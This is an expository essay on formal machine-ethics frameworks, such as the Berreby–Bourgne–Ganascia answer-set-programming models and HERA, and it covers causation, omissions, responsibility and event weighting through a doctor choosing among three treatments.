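# Machine ethics with weighted events: how formal models derive permissible actions, and where they fall short

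## What these systems do and the ideas they rest on

Machine ethics, also known as computational ethics, is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to build moral considerations into machines' decisions. Some systems learn from cases that people have already judged. Others start from a moral theory developed by philosophers, which a programmer translates into rules that a computer can apply. In *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) call the first approach bottom-up and the second top-down.

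Given a description of a situation, a top-down system determines which of the available actions are permissible. In the lecture *Éthique et causalité*, Bourgne (2023), one of the designers of such systems, lists their inputs and output. The inputs are a set of actions and a context, meaning the starting situation and the ways it can develop. The user also supplies one or more ethical principles. The output is the set of actions that each principle permits. Bourgne notes that one could instead ask for a single best action, a ranking, or a score for every action. A set of permissible actions gives less guidance than any of these, because it may be empty, or it may contain several actions and leave something other than the moral theory to choose among them.

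### A doctor with three treatments

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, tried out their system on a doctor who has three experimental treatments for a harrowing disease. The doctor simulates giving each treatment to a group of 100 patients, with these results:

| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
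| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 |

Thirty of Gamma's 50 cures depend on organs from the 30 patients whom Gamma kills. Those 30 recipients would also have died without a transplant. Cures and deaths both increase from Alpha to Gamma, and moral theories can disagree about that trade-off and about cures that depend on killing.

The model has no chance in it, although its numbers look like probabilities. Once the doctor chooses a treatment, every patient's outcome is fixed. *Cadre déclaratif modulaire d’évaluation d’actions selon différents principes éthiques*, a longer French version by Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia from 2018, explains that the numbers come from how common each of the disease's six variants is. The doctor knows this, but no test shows which patient has which variant, and the treatments act too fast for the doctor to adjust them afterwards.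 Gamma cures the 20 patients with one variant and kills the 30 who have any of three others. Of the remaining 50, 30 receive a transplant and 20 stay as they were.

### The Good and the Right

Philosophers distinguish a theory of the Good, which is an account of which events are good or bad and how much, from a theory of the Right, which is an account of what a person may do. Two doctors can agree that a death is exactly as bad as a cure is good and still disagree about whether to give Gamma, because one of them objects to curing people with the organs of patients whom the treatment killed. Their disagreement is about the Right. Despite the name, "rights" such as the right to life usually belong to a theory of the Good in these systems, because they are among the standards by which events count as good or bad.

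Consequentialist theories judge an action only by what it brings about, so they need a theory of the Good before they can say anything about the Right. Utilitarians define the Good as the happiness or well-being of everyone affected, ethical egoists define it as their own interest, and the philosopher Robert Nozick described a "utilitarianism of rights" that maximises respect for individual rights. Deontological theories hold that at least part of an action's moral value lies in the action itself, usually because some duty or prohibition covers it. If lying is wrong in this sense, a lie is wrong even when it produces the best outcome. Some theories mix the two approaches, such as the doctrine of double effect, which forbids harm as a means but also requires that the good done be in proportion to the harm.

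Bourgne lists virtue ethics, which centres on the character of the person acting, as a third tradition. Programmers have mostly not worked on it. In *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022) observe that consequentialist and deontological principles are easier to formalise than newer ideas such as the ethics of care. This is a practical reason for choosing those principles, but it isn't evidence that they are correct.

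### Events, fluents and rules with exceptions

The systems in the Berreby line describe the doctor's situation, and how it changes, using events and fluents. An event happens at a particular time. A fluent is a fact that can be true at one time and false at another, such as "this patient is alive". Some events are actions, which need a decision by the agent (the person or machine whose conduct is under assessment). Others are automatic events, which follow as soon as their conditions hold. Giving Gamma is an action. The deaths are automatic events, and in the 2018 version so are the transplants, so a doctor who gives Gamma has committed to the whole protocol. The systems work out which fluents hold at each time from the events that have occurred, using the event calculus, a logic that Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986.

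Moral rules also have exceptions, which classical logic handles badly because new information never removes an old conclusion, as it can in everyday reasoning. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, give the stock example in which we conclude that a bird can fly, then drop the conclusion when we learn that it is a penguin. They think moral judgement works in much the same way. We may condemn a theft and then change our minds on learning what else the thief could have done. Reasoning in which a conclusion stands until something defeats it is called default reasoning.

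Answer set programming (ASP) is a programming language family built for defaults. A program in it consists of facts and rules, and a piece of software called a solver finds every set of conclusions consistent with them. Here is a complete program of three lines:

```
act(take_boat).
imp(A) :- act(A), harmful(A).
per(A) :- act(A), not imp(A).
```

The first line states the fact that taking the boat is an available action. The sign `:-` means "if", the capital `A` stands for any action, and `not` means "the solver cannot derive that". So an action is impermissible if it is harmful, and permissible if the solver cannot derive that it is impermissible. From these lines, the solver derives `per(take_boat)`. If the programmer adds the fact `harmful(take_boat).`, the solver derives `imp(take_boat)` and no longer derives `per(take_boat)`, even though no line was removed.

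To test a candidate set of conclusions, the solver assumes that everything outside the set is false, uses that assumption to evaluate every `not` in the program, and applies the remaining rules. If they produce exactly the candidate set, it is an answer set. For the three lines above, the set containing `act(take_boat)` and `per(take_boat)` passes, but the set containing `act(take_boat)` and `imp(take_boat)` fails because no rule produces `imp(take_boat)` when nothing is known to be harmful. A program can have several answer sets or none. The program for the doctor has exactly one, because the treatment given determines everything else in it.

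All eight theories of the Right in the 2017 paper end with a rule of the same form as the third line, which makes an action permissible when the program can derive no objection to it. This suits the moral view that people may do as they like unless there is a reason against it. But if the programmer forgets to record a harm, the solver returns "permissible", and the output looks the same as it would if the description were complete.

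### The four models

Berreby and her co-authors split the work into four models and define an ethical assessment framework F as the combination of them:

F = ⟨A, C, G, R⟩

A is the action model. It contains the initial situation, the conditions and effects of each event, and general rules for how the world changes over time. It takes the actions to try as input and passes on an event trace, a record of which events occur and which fluents hold at each moment. For the doctor, it runs three separate simulations from the same starting point, one per treatment.

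C is the causal model and, like A, has no moral content. It takes the event trace and the list of conditions and effects, and passes on a causal trace, which records what led to what. In the Gamma simulation, this trace includes the link from deaths to cures.

G, the model of the Good, starts from the values or rights that matter in the case (together called "modalities") and from statements about which kinds of event uphold or damage them. It classifies each event as good or bad and passes this on with a number for how good or bad it is. The doctor in the paper cares about helpfulness, and in a second run about the right to life.

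R is the model of the Right. It takes in the causal trace, and also the output of G if the theory in question looks at consequences. A purely deontological theory can do without G, though it may need other information, such as what the agent is aiming at. R passes on the verdicts. In symbols, with Acts for the set of actions under assessment:

Permissible(F, Acts) = { a ∈ Acts : A, C, G, R ⊨ permissible(a) }

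The sign ⊨ means "together entail", so an action is permissible when that conclusion follows from all four models combined. The 2018 version adds a label for the principle, because an action can be permissible under one theory but not another.

The division lets a researcher replace the doctor's theory of the Good, keep the other three models as they are, and see which verdicts change. Berreby and colleagues also report that running the models one after another was 8 to 14 times faster on their examples than running them as one large program.

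### Why derive the verdict at all

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia built the framework because they thought earlier researchers had come close to simply writing down which actions are wrong instead of deriving it. Their 2015 paper criticizes a model of the trolley problem by Pereira and Saptawijaya. In one version of the problem, a runaway train is about to kill five workmen, and a bystander can save them by pushing an onlooker off a bridge into its path. The program forbids intentional killing, but it classes the push as intentional killing because the programmer wrote a line saying that stopping the train with a human being counts as intentional killing. Nothing in the program explains why this death is a means and the death in another version is a side effect.

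Berreby and colleagues criticize this for several reasons. Each new scenario needs a new program, even if it shares most of its features with an old one. The programmer asserts the link between an action and its result, so there is no basis for discussing responsibility. Nor can anyone use such a program to compare theories, because the same lines of code mix the theory with the facts. They want to shift the "burden of moral reasoning" from the programmer to the program.

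Sarmiento and colleagues point out that a hand-written link can also distort the moral question. In one version of the trolley problem, a bystander pulls a lever that diverts the train onto a side track, where it kills one person. Some programmers have encoded the death as a direct effect of pulling the lever. This makes pulling the lever the same sort of act as shooting someone, so a theory that forbids intrinsically bad acts will condemn it because of the encoding. Sarmiento and colleagues would encode only that the lever moves the train and let the program work out the rest.

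Less of the burden moves than that aim suggests, because the programmer of the doctor's case still writes that killing is the opposite of helpful and that the aim of giving a treatment is to cure. Berreby and colleagues concede that their framework handles intention only implicitly. However, the programmer no longer writes a verdict on giving Gamma. The moral input attaches to kinds of event, so it also applies to any other action that leads to such an event. This is a gain, but the result still depends on the quality of those inputs.

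### From 2015 to 2026

The 2015 paper applied one principle, the doctrine of double effect, to one dilemma, the trolley problem. The 2017 framework generalised it to eight theories, five consequentialist and three deontological. *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018) added plans of several actions and treated omissions as events, because we also blame people for what they fail to do. *ACE modular framework for computational ethics* (2021) extended this work to several agents and simultaneous events. ACE stands for action, causality and ethics. It has three layers instead of the 2017 design's four models, and the ethical layer contains both the Good and the Right.

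HERA (hybrid ethical reasoning agents) achieves the same thing with a different formalism. In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) describe a situation with true-or-false variables for actions and consequences, linked by equations, and write each moral principle as a logical formula. An option is permissible under a principle if the formula is true. They too want to apply several principles side by side. They argue that an action permissible under all of them may be acceptable to more people, and that when the principles conflict, a robot can hesitate and ask a human.

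Bourgne complained in his 2023 lecture that structural equations have no explicit time and do not separate states from events, but the Paris group has since moved some way towards them. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, October 2026) extends the approach from physical actions to lies, truthful statements and silence, using ASP rules modelled on structural equations. It keeps whole-number weights on events. Its main addition is to use one set of facts for what the speaker believes and another for what is true, so a lie's expected consequences can differ from its actual ones.

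Icard and colleagues present their rules as general, so that a new moral situation requires changing only the facts. Two variants of their main example support this. But in a follow-up that November, *Honest but Wrong*, Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026) had to write a new rule to create a duty to correct mistakes. In their example, a legal assistant tells a client in good faith that the deadline for an appeal is 30 days, then learns that it is 15. They prove that their earlier duty of honesty never requires the assistant to correct the mistake, since it tests each statement against what the speaker believed when making it.

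## Predicting what each option would do and what it would cause

Before a program can apply any moral rule, it has to work out what would happen under each option. For the doctor, it has to derive that Gamma leads to 30 deaths and 50 cures, and that 30 of the cures come from the deaths. In their 2017 framework, Berreby and colleagues derive this from general rules, which stay the same in every scenario, and a list of facts about the specific scenario.

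### How facts change over time

For each event, the programmer lists the fluents that must be true for it to happen (its preconditions) and the fluents that it makes true or false (its effects). The programmer also lists the fluents that are true at the start. With plainer names than the original, and without the declarations that a solver needs, the general rules look like this:

```
holds(S,F,0)   :- initially(F).
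holds(S,F,T+1) :- occurs(S,E,T), starts(E,F).
holds(S,F,T+1) :- holds(S,F,T), not ended(S,F,T), not momentary(F).
ended(S,F,T)   :- occurs(S,E,T), ends(E,F).
lacking(S,E,T) :- needs(E,F), not holds(S,F,T).
occurs(S,U,T)  :- automatic(U), not lacking(S,U,T).
occurs(S,A,T)  :- performs(S,A,T), not lacking(S,A,T).
```

Here `S` is a simulation, `T` a time, `F` a fluent, `E` any event, `U` an automatic event and `A` an action. A fluent is true at time 0 if the programmer listed it, and true later if an event has just started it. The line containing `not ended` expresses inertia, meaning that a fluent that is true now stays true at the next moment unless some event ends it. Without inertia, the programmer would have to state separately that giving Gamma leaves the hospital standing and the doctor employed, and so on for every pair of an event and a fluent. Logicians call the problem of avoiding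 all those statements the frame problem, and inertia rules are a standard solution.

Automatic events repeat as long as their preconditions hold, so some fluents have to be momentary, lasting one time step. A patient's good reaction to a drug is one of these. If it persisted, the program would cure the same patient again at every later step.

The Gamma simulation then runs as follows, leaving out the fluents that matter only for the moral assessment:

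| Time | Facts that hold | Events that occur |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gamma is available | The doctor gives Gamma |
| 1 | Gamma is available; 20 patients react well, 30 badly and 20 not at all | 20 patients recover, 30 die, 20 stay as they were |
| 2 | Gamma is available; the deaths have benefited 30 more patients | Those 30 patients recover |
| 3 | Gamma is available | None |

The benefit at time 2 comes from a line that the programmer wrote by hand, for Gamma only, saying that one patient's death causes a benefit to another. The solver derives the rest, including that giving Gamma at time 0 causes all 50 cures.

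The letter `S` keeps the simulations of the three treatments apart, so they can all run in one program. In the 2015 version, each action had its own answer set, and a rule cannot compare facts from two answer sets. With all the simulations in one answer set, a rule can compare the treatments and determine that one has worse results than another.

### HERA's equations

HERA has no clock. Lindner and colleagues describe a situation with a causal agency model, which has six parts, written (A, C, F, I, u, W):

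- A is a set of true-or-false variables for actions.
- C is a set of true-or-false variables for consequences.
- F contains one equation for each consequence, which determines its value from the values of other variables.
- I lists what the agent intends with each action. The action itself is always on the list, and the agent can only intend consequences that the action influences.
- u gives each action and consequence a whole-number weight.
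- W is the set of options. Each option makes exactly one action variable true.

The Gamma treatment could be modeled in this format with three equations. Let g stand for giving Gamma, k for the 30 deaths, o for the availability of organs and c for the 30 cures by transplant. The equations are k := g, o := k and c := o. If the doctor chooses g, then k is true, which makes o true, which makes c true. If the doctor chooses another treatment, k, o and c are all false.

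Lindner and colleagues require the equations to be acyclic, meaning that no chain of dependence leads from a variable back to itself. One variable depends on another if changing only the second can change the first. Given a choice of action, a program can then compute the consequences in layers, starting with those that depend only on actions. This would fail with a cycle such as p := q and q := p, because the equations would be satisfied whether p and q were both true or both false.

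The restriction makes feedback awkward to describe. Suppose pain keeps a patient awake and lack of sleep makes the pain worse. The event calculus can represent this as pain at time 1, sleeplessness at time 2 and more pain at time 3. A HERA modeller has to create separate variables for tonight's pain and tomorrow's. But HERA's models are short, and someone with no training in logic programming can read one from a diagram of arrows.

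### Why a forecast is not enough

Holding an agent responsible for every difference between the world before and after an action can blame them for harm that someone else caused. Sarmiento and colleagues show this with a variant of the trolley problem in which a hitman shoots one of the people on the tracks before the train diverts. That person was alive at the start and is dead at the end, so this method attributes the death to whoever controls the switch. The researchers argue that such mistakes become unavoidable once several agents can act at the same time.

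Some moral rules also depend on how the consequences are connected to each other. A forecast of 30 deaths and 50 cures is the same whether the cured patients received organs from the dead or responded well to the drug. Anyone who objects to using deaths as a means needs to tell these cases apart.

So a model needs a definition of what philosophers call actual causation, which concerns particular events ("Gamma killed these patients") rather than general tendencies ("drugs like Gamma kill people"). The systems here use three definitions.

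In the 2017 framework, an event causes a fact if the event occurs, the programmer listed the fact among its effects, and the fact is true at the next moment. A fact contributes to an event if it is one of the event's preconditions and is true when the event occurs. The program joins these links into chains. For example, giving Gamma leads to bad reactions, which lead to deaths, which lead to a benefit for other patients, which leads to their recovery.

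As printed, the rules do not check that the fact was false before the event, or that it stayed true until the later event that required it. Suppose Ann opens a valve, Bob closes it, Carol opens it again, and a flood follows when someone starts the pump. Ann's action had "the valve is open" as an effect, and an open valve was a precondition of the flood, so the program lists both Ann and Carol as causes.

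**The but-for test.** Lindner and colleagues count y as a cause of an outcome φ if φ would not have happened but for y. To test this, they use an intervention, which forces a variable to take a value regardless of its own equation. In symbols, y is a but-for cause of φ in model M under option w if

M, w ⊨ y ∧ φ  and  M{¬y}, w ⊨ ¬φ

For y to cause φ, both must be true as things stand, and φ must become false when the model is altered to make y false. In the Gamma equations, forcing k to be false while g stays true makes o and then c false. The deaths therefore caused the transplant cures.

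Sarmiento and colleagues use a regularity-based definition of causation. It formalises a test that the legal scholar Richard Wright developed for deciding who is liable for an injury. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were together enough for the outcome, and if the set would not have been enough without it. Lawyers call this the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition can be a cause even if the outcome could have happened in some other way without it.

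For a single fact, the formal version is simple. Write S(t) for the state of the world at time t. An event e at time t directly causes a fact l to be true at a later time t′ if

1. l is false in S(t),
2. l becomes true when e occurs in S(t), and
3. l stays true at every moment after t, up to and including t′.

Ann fails the third condition because Bob closed the valve. If an outcome requires several facts together, whatever caused any of them is a cause of the outcome. If any of several combinations of facts could have produced the outcome, the program examines each combination that was actually in place. It then traces the causes backwards, finding what caused the conditions that triggered each automatic event, until it reaches an agent's action. Sarmiento and colleagues prove that their ASP program derives exactly the causes given by their definition, provided the programmer's formulas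 meet some conditions on how they are written.

### Two factories upstream of a village

The definitions give different results when an outcome has more than one sufficient cause, which philosophers call overdetermination. Sarmiento and colleagues give the example of a village that takes its drinking water from a river. The village's treatment plant can clean the water only while pollution stays below a threshold. Upstream, one factory makes loudspeakers and another makes life-saving medicines. Either factory alone discharges enough wastewater to exceed the plant's capacity, because the equipment that normally cleans the medicine factory's water has broken down. In one version, both factories start production at the same time. In another, the loudspeaker factory starts first, and the village has already lost its water when the medicine factory's discharge arrives.

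| Definition | Both start together | Loudspeakers start first |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of effects and preconditions | Both are causes | Both are causes, if the plant's fault can recur |
| But-for test | Neither is a cause | Neither is a cause |
| Regularity-based definition | Both are causes | Only the loudspeaker factory is a cause |

The but-for test does worst. If the loudspeaker factory had stayed shut, the medicine factory would have polluted the river anyway, and vice versa, so under this test neither factory caused the village to lose its water. HERA also treats the two versions as the same case, unless the modeller adds variables for different times, because its equations don't represent which factory started first. This omission also means that throwing a man off a sinking boat does not count as causing his death in HERA, since he would have drowned anyway.

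Lindner and colleagues know that the but-for test has this weakness, but they judge the more elaborate definitions of the computer scientist Joseph Halpern unnecessary for their examples. The definitions Halpern developed with Judea Pearl handle such cases by applying the but-for test while holding some other variables fixed, even where the equations would have changed them. One could, for example, hold the medicine factory's discharge at zero and then ask what difference the loudspeaker factory makes. Sarmiento and colleagues object that this mixes fiction into what should be a factual inquiry, and they quote Halpern as saying that he is "sort of violating the way the world works". They also object that somebody has to decide which variables may be held fixed.

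The chain of effects and preconditions handles the simultaneous version well, but its treatment of the staggered version depends on a detail of the program. Once pollution is above the threshold, it stays there by inertia, so the plant's fault is an automatic event that recurs at every later moment. When the medicine factory's discharge arrives, "pollution is above the threshold" is one of its effects and is true afterwards, so the program links the discharge to the next recurrence of the fault. A programmer can avoid this by letting the fault happen only once, but must anticipate the problem.

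Under the regularity-based definition, the late discharge has no actual effect because the pollution was already above the threshold, as most people would expect. But the definition's results also depend on which facts the modeller chooses, as another of Sarmiento and colleagues' examples shows. A person is strapped to electrodes in a circuit with three switches in parallel, any one of which can complete the circuit. Someone closes switch 2. A moment later, someone else closes switch 3 while a fourth person turns on the power, and the victim gets a shock. Under the definition, closing switch 3 is a cause, although switch 2 would have been enough. Sarmiento and colleagues considered excluding it, but decided that coming second may reduce a person's responsibility without changing the facts about causation.

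That answer is defensible, but it follows from giving each switch its own fluent. The modeller could also have described the circuit truthfully with a single fluent, "at least one switch is closed". Closing switch 3 would then have changed nothing, and the person who closed it would not be a cause.

*A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (Liu and Belle, 2025) keeps the but-for idea and gives it a richer formalism. Like Bourgne, Liu and Belle object that structural equations have no explicit time. They define a cause as, roughly, the shortest opening stretch of a history of actions whose deletion stops the outcome, where any later action that becomes impossible is deleted too. In the factory example, the two launches are a cause together, because deleting only the first leaves the second to do the damage. This is better than finding that neither launch was a cause, but it doesn't show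 that the loudspeaker factory's launch took effect first.

### A child whom nobody rescues

People also blame each other for what they fail to do, for example when a bystander could easily pull a drowning child out of the water but does nothing.

The 2017 framework has no event for the bystander's inaction. The child is in the water, so the drowning follows automatically, and the chain of causes leads back to whatever put the child there. If a programmer added an action called "do nothing", it would have no effects and so would not count as a cause of the drowning.

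HERA has a variable for refraining. Let r stand for rescuing the child, n for refraining and d for the drowning, with the equation d := ¬r. The bystander chooses n. The test for whether refraining caused the death is to set n to false. Since r stays false, the child still drowns, so refraining is not a cause. But the definition also allows a negated variable to be a cause, and ¬r passes the test because setting r to true saves the child. So "the bystander did not rescue the child" is a cause of the death, but "the bystander refrained" is not. Lindner and colleagues deliberately described the bystander as refraining because they wanted a model in which refraining never directly causes harm, although it may let harm happen. This is a substantive moral position that many consequentialists would reject.

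The regularity-based definition can treat an absence as a condition. The child drowns because the child is in the water and nobody has pulled the child out. The second condition already holds at the start of the scenario. Sarmiento and colleagues assign every fact that is true at the start to a placeholder event standing for the unmodelled past, so the program traces the missing rescue to the placeholder rather than to the bystander. They say an ethical assessment should take account of an agent's failure to avert harm, but leave this to future work.

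In 2018, Berreby and colleagues defined an omission as an event that occurs when an agent could perform an action but does not. Its effects are the reverse of the action's. Rescuing the child would make "the child is in the water" false, so omitting the rescue has "the child is in the water" as an effect. This fact is a precondition of the drowning, so the omission is a cause of the drowning. The omissions of everyone else on the beach who could have helped are causes too.

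This works only because of the gap in the chain definition described earlier. Under the rule that an event must make something newly true, which clears the medicine factory, the omission would have no effect, because the child was already in the water before the bystander did nothing. Simply combining omissions from the 2018 paper with causes from the 2022 paper therefore can't be expected to cover both kinds of case.

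The 2018 paper also distinguishes causal relations that the earlier work had treated as one. An event *causes* an automatic event, but it only *enables* another person's action, because that person still has to decide. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat then harms Sam, John enables Pat's action and Pat causes the harm. When an event stops something from happening, it *prevents* an automatic event or *excludes* an action. An automatic event is prevented only if it was otherwise about to happen, so stopping a car on an empty road does not prevent a collision.

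By default, enabling another person's action does not count as enabling what that person goes on to cause. Berreby and colleagues note that philosophers of law disagree about this. Some say that an accomplice causes the main offender's wrong, and a programmer who agrees can add one rule to treat accomplices that way.

### Four questions about what else could have happened

In 2015 Berreby and colleagues rejected the but-for test as a definition of cause, using a standard example in which Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle while Billy stands ready to throw if she doesn't. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, but she still broke it. In 2018 they brought counterfactuals back to help assess how responsible an agent is. Their program first finds the causes by following chains of effects and preconditions, then runs four further tests on each action or omission it found.

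To answer these questions, the program generates alternative histories that share the same past up to the moment of the agent's choice. Together, they cover every combination of choices the agents could have made from then on.

| Property | It holds if |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual validity | the outcome disappears when the agent reverses this one choice and all other choices stay the same as far as possible |
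| Criticality (also "cruciality") | the outcome occurs in none of the histories where the agent chooses otherwise |
| Extrinsic necessity | the outcome occurs in all of the histories where the agent chooses otherwise |
| Elicited necessity | the outcome occurs in all of the histories where the agent makes this choice |

Berreby and colleagues illustrate the method with a man called Paul, who comes across a car wreck. He gives the injured driver first aid, takes him to safety and calls for help, and the driver recovers fully. If Paul had not called, the driver would have recovered only partly, but Paul could then have helped him with rehabilitation exercises, which would also have led to a full recovery.

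Paul's call is counterfactually valid because the driver does not recover fully when the program removes the call and adds no new actions. The call is not critical, because rehabilitation could also have led to full recovery. Full recovery was not extrinsically necessary, since Paul could have chosen not to call and not to help with the exercises. It does have elicited necessity, because no choice left open after the call could prevent it.

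The four properties constrain one another. A critical choice is also counterfactually valid, and a choice is neither if the outcome was bound to happen anyway. Berreby and colleagues suggest that validity, criticality and elicited necessity tend to increase an agent's responsibility, while extrinsic necessity tends to reduce it, but they don't say by how much or give a rule for reaching a verdict from the four properties. They do show how to build other researchers' definitions from these properties. For example, in one account, an agent is actively responsible for an outcome if the agent made it inevitable when it wasn't already, which is elicited necessity without extrinsic necessity.

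When both factories start at once, the loudspeaker factory's decision is not counterfactually valid, because the village would have lost its water anyway. But the loss was not extrinsically necessary, because the medicine factory could also have stayed shut, so the loudspeaker factory's managers can't claim that nobody could have prevented it.

Some of the paper's own examples don't clearly fit its formal definition of extrinsic necessity. In one, a person pockets money from the floor and reasons that someone else would have taken it. Under the definition, the loss of the money was extrinsically necessary only if it would have happened whatever anyone chose, and the next passer-by could have chosen to leave the money alone. In another, a gangster says that another member of the mob would have committed the murder if he hadn't. Berreby and colleagues present this as a case where necessity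 seems too weak an excuse, but under their definition the death wasn't extrinsically necessary if the model treats the other gangster's conduct as a choice.

The amount of computation the method needs also grows quickly with the number of choices. Twenty independent yes-or-no choices produce 2²⁰ histories, more than a million. The paper leaves overdetermination, the most serious problem for the but-for test, to later work.

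### What nobody wrote down

All of this reasoning starts from lists that somebody wrote, and the programs treat gaps in those lists as information. If an event is missing, the program assumes it never happens. If an effect is missing, inertia keeps the old fact in place. If a fact is missing from the description of the starting point, the program treats it as false. Logicians call this last convention the closed-world assumption. It is much more reasonable for a railway timetable, where an unlisted train probably does not run, than for a list of a patient's allergies, which may be incomplete.

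In an example from Sarmiento and colleagues, an agent has to decide whether a government may make a vaccine compulsory. At first the conflict is between personal liberty and collective safety. It changes if a large part of the population is allergic to the vaccine, and changes again if most of the allergic people belong to one ethnic group. They use the example to argue for describing situations in more detail, and they concede that existing systems are still far from handling real cases. But their own program sets every fluent to false at the start unless the programmer declares it true, so if nobody has checked for allergies, it will proceed as if there were none.

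In ASP, the programmer can declare that a fact is either true or false without saying which, and the solver then produces an answer set for each possibility. An action that harms nobody in one answer set but kills people in another at least shows up as a risk. However, each unknown fact can double the number of answer sets, and someone still has to decide what to do when an action's outcome differs between them. Above all, this only helps with unknowns the programmer has thought of.

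A program can contain errors of this kind and still reach the same verdict. Berreby and colleagues printed the full trace of their 2015 trolley program for the case in which the bystander pulls the switch. At time 0, the switch moves the train onto the side track, while the automatic event that moves the train forward carries it along the main track. At time 1 the train is therefore on both tracks, which the program allows because nobody wrote down the obvious fact that a train cannot be in two places at once. A rule about priorities between events then cancels any further movement along the main track, and the extra train disappears at time 2 because the train's position is a momentary fluent. The error does not affect the verdict here because the workmen are on section 4. If they had been on section 1, the train would have hit them under the printed rules, even after the bystander had diverted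 it.

HERA also depends on its modeller, who must build its causal agency models by hand. Lindner and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work, and hope that robots will one day learn these models from observation or conversation.

### Deciding which facts are relevant

Even a longer list would leave facts out, because the number of facts about any situation is unlimited. The modeller therefore has to select which facts to include, and the selection can settle the moral question in advance. The doctor's program contains the number of patients who die and the source of the organs, but not whether the patients agreed to take part in an experiment. A programmer could add a rule that forbids experiments without consent, but the program would lack the facts needed to apply it.

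Philosophers also use the name "frame problem" for this wider difficulty. *The Frame Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, dates the problem's first significant appearance in philosophy to a 1978 work by Daniel Dennett. He asked how a creature with many beliefs can keep them roughly accurate when it acts. Jerry Fodor later asked how a robot's program determines which beliefs to reconsider after the robot has begun some course of action. An inertia rule preserves facts that no listed event changes, but it doesn't determine which facts and events belong on the list, so it leaves this question unanswered.

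The problem of relevance has persistently resisted solution within a common picture in cognitive science, in which thinking is the manipulation of representations according to rules that could be written into a computer program. In *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* (2009), Horgan and Timmons treat this as evidence that no set of exceptionless general principles can fully capture morality, and that people don't need such principles to become morally competent. Their position favours particularism, the view that moral judgement depends on the particular case in a way that general principles cannot fully capture, over generalism, which holds that they can.

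If they are right, better lists would not solve the problem for machine ethics, because programmers would still be trying to state in rules something that rules cannot fully state. Default reasoning helps a little because it allows principles to have exceptions, but programmers have to write down those exceptions too, or at least the features of a situation that trigger them.

A generalist can reply that this confuses whether a principle is true with whether anyone can apply it. "Do whatever has the best consequences" has no exceptions, but it is extremely hard to follow because any fact might affect the consequences. The frame problem explains this difficulty but is no reason to think the principle is false. This reply seems right, and it weakens the claim that morality itself resists general principles. But it doesn't address the claim about human competence, and it doesn't help someone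 building a machine, who needs a principle that the machine can apply.

Briggs makes a narrower complaint in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* that may matter more in practice. He observes that work in machine ethics had concentrated on choosing the right action once somebody has supplied a well-formed moral problem, and he uses a simple task to show that machines need more than this ability. People may try to trick a morally sensitive machine, so it needs sophisticated mental abilities to avoid being led into wrongdoing. The systems described here have no such defence. Suppose the doctor's program applies a rule against using deaths as a means. Someone who wants it to approve Gamma could falsely enter all 50 cures as direct effects of the drug, and the program would correctly derive the consequences of that false description.

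## Putting numbers on events

The causal trace for Gamma contains 30 deaths and 50 cures, but it does not label the deaths as bad or the cures as good. The theory of the Good adds these labels. In the 2017 framework, Berreby and colleagues first classify each event as good or bad according to some value or right, then calculate its weight.

### Values and rights classify events differently

If the modality is a value, such as helpfulness, the programmer lists the kinds of event that display the value and the kinds that display its opposite. An event that involves people is good if it is on the first list, bad if it is on the second, and neither good nor bad otherwise. The doctor counts curing as helpful, killing as the opposite, and leaving a patient unchanged as neither.

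If the modality is a right, the programmer lists only the events that violate it. Every other event that involves people is good in relation to that right, so there are no neutral events. Berreby and colleagues base this on Nozick's idea that respect for rights is itself part of the Good. A drug that does nothing for a patient therefore counts as good by the right to life, because it does not kill the patient.

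This makes omissions from the list more dangerous for rights than for values. If the programmer forgets to write that killing violates the right to life, the solver derives that killing is good, and Gamma's 30 deaths improve its score. The deaths would have no effect on the score if the programmer instead forgot to write that killing is unhelpful.

### The weighting formula

The weight of an event depends on three numbers: how many people it affects (n), how much weight their group has (g) and how much weight the modality has (m). The program multiplies them, adds up the results for everything good about the event, and subtracts the results for everything bad about it:

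weight(event) = Σ n × g × m (good) − Σ n × g × m (bad)

An action's weight is the sum of the weights of all the events it causes. If an event is good by one modality and bad by another, both judgments count toward the event's weight.

Berreby and colleagues illustrate group weights by suggesting that saving children may matter more than saving adults, and modality weights by suggesting that the right to life may matter more than the right to property. Their formula works with any weights, including ones most people would find offensive.

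Multiplying by the number of people is also a moral choice, because it makes five deaths exactly five times as bad as one. People sometimes defend this by saying that everyone counts equally, but Muñoz (2024), in *Each counts for one*, argues that equality alone implies neither that larger numbers count for more nor that they don't.

Weighted sums are common in machine ethics. Dyoub and colleagues describe two earlier systems, MedEthEx for medical dilemmas and EthEl for reminding patients in eldercare to take their medication. Both score each action by a weighted sum of how well it satisfies several duties and choose the action with the highest score. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer the weights from people's behaviour instead of asking a programmer for them, but also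 combine the values in a weighted sum.

### The doctor's totals

The doctor gives every patient and every modality a weight of 1, so the totals are easy to check by hand:

| Treatment | By helpfulness | By the right to life |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 − 20 = −5 | 15 + 65 − 20 = 60 |
| Beta | 30 − 25 = 5 | 30 + 45 − 25 = 50 |
| Gamma | 50 − 30 = 20 | 50 + 20 − 30 = 40 |

Scoring the treatments by the right to life instead of helpfulness reverses their ranking, although their effects are the same. The ranking reverses because each unchanged patient, who added nothing to the helpfulness score, now counts as much as a cured patient. Alpha leaves 65 patients unchanged, and they provide most of its 60 points.

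Each patient adds or subtracts 1, so the right-to-life total is the number of patients minus twice the number of deaths, regardless of how many are cured. A doctor who cares only about not killing people might accept that, and Alpha kills the fewest.

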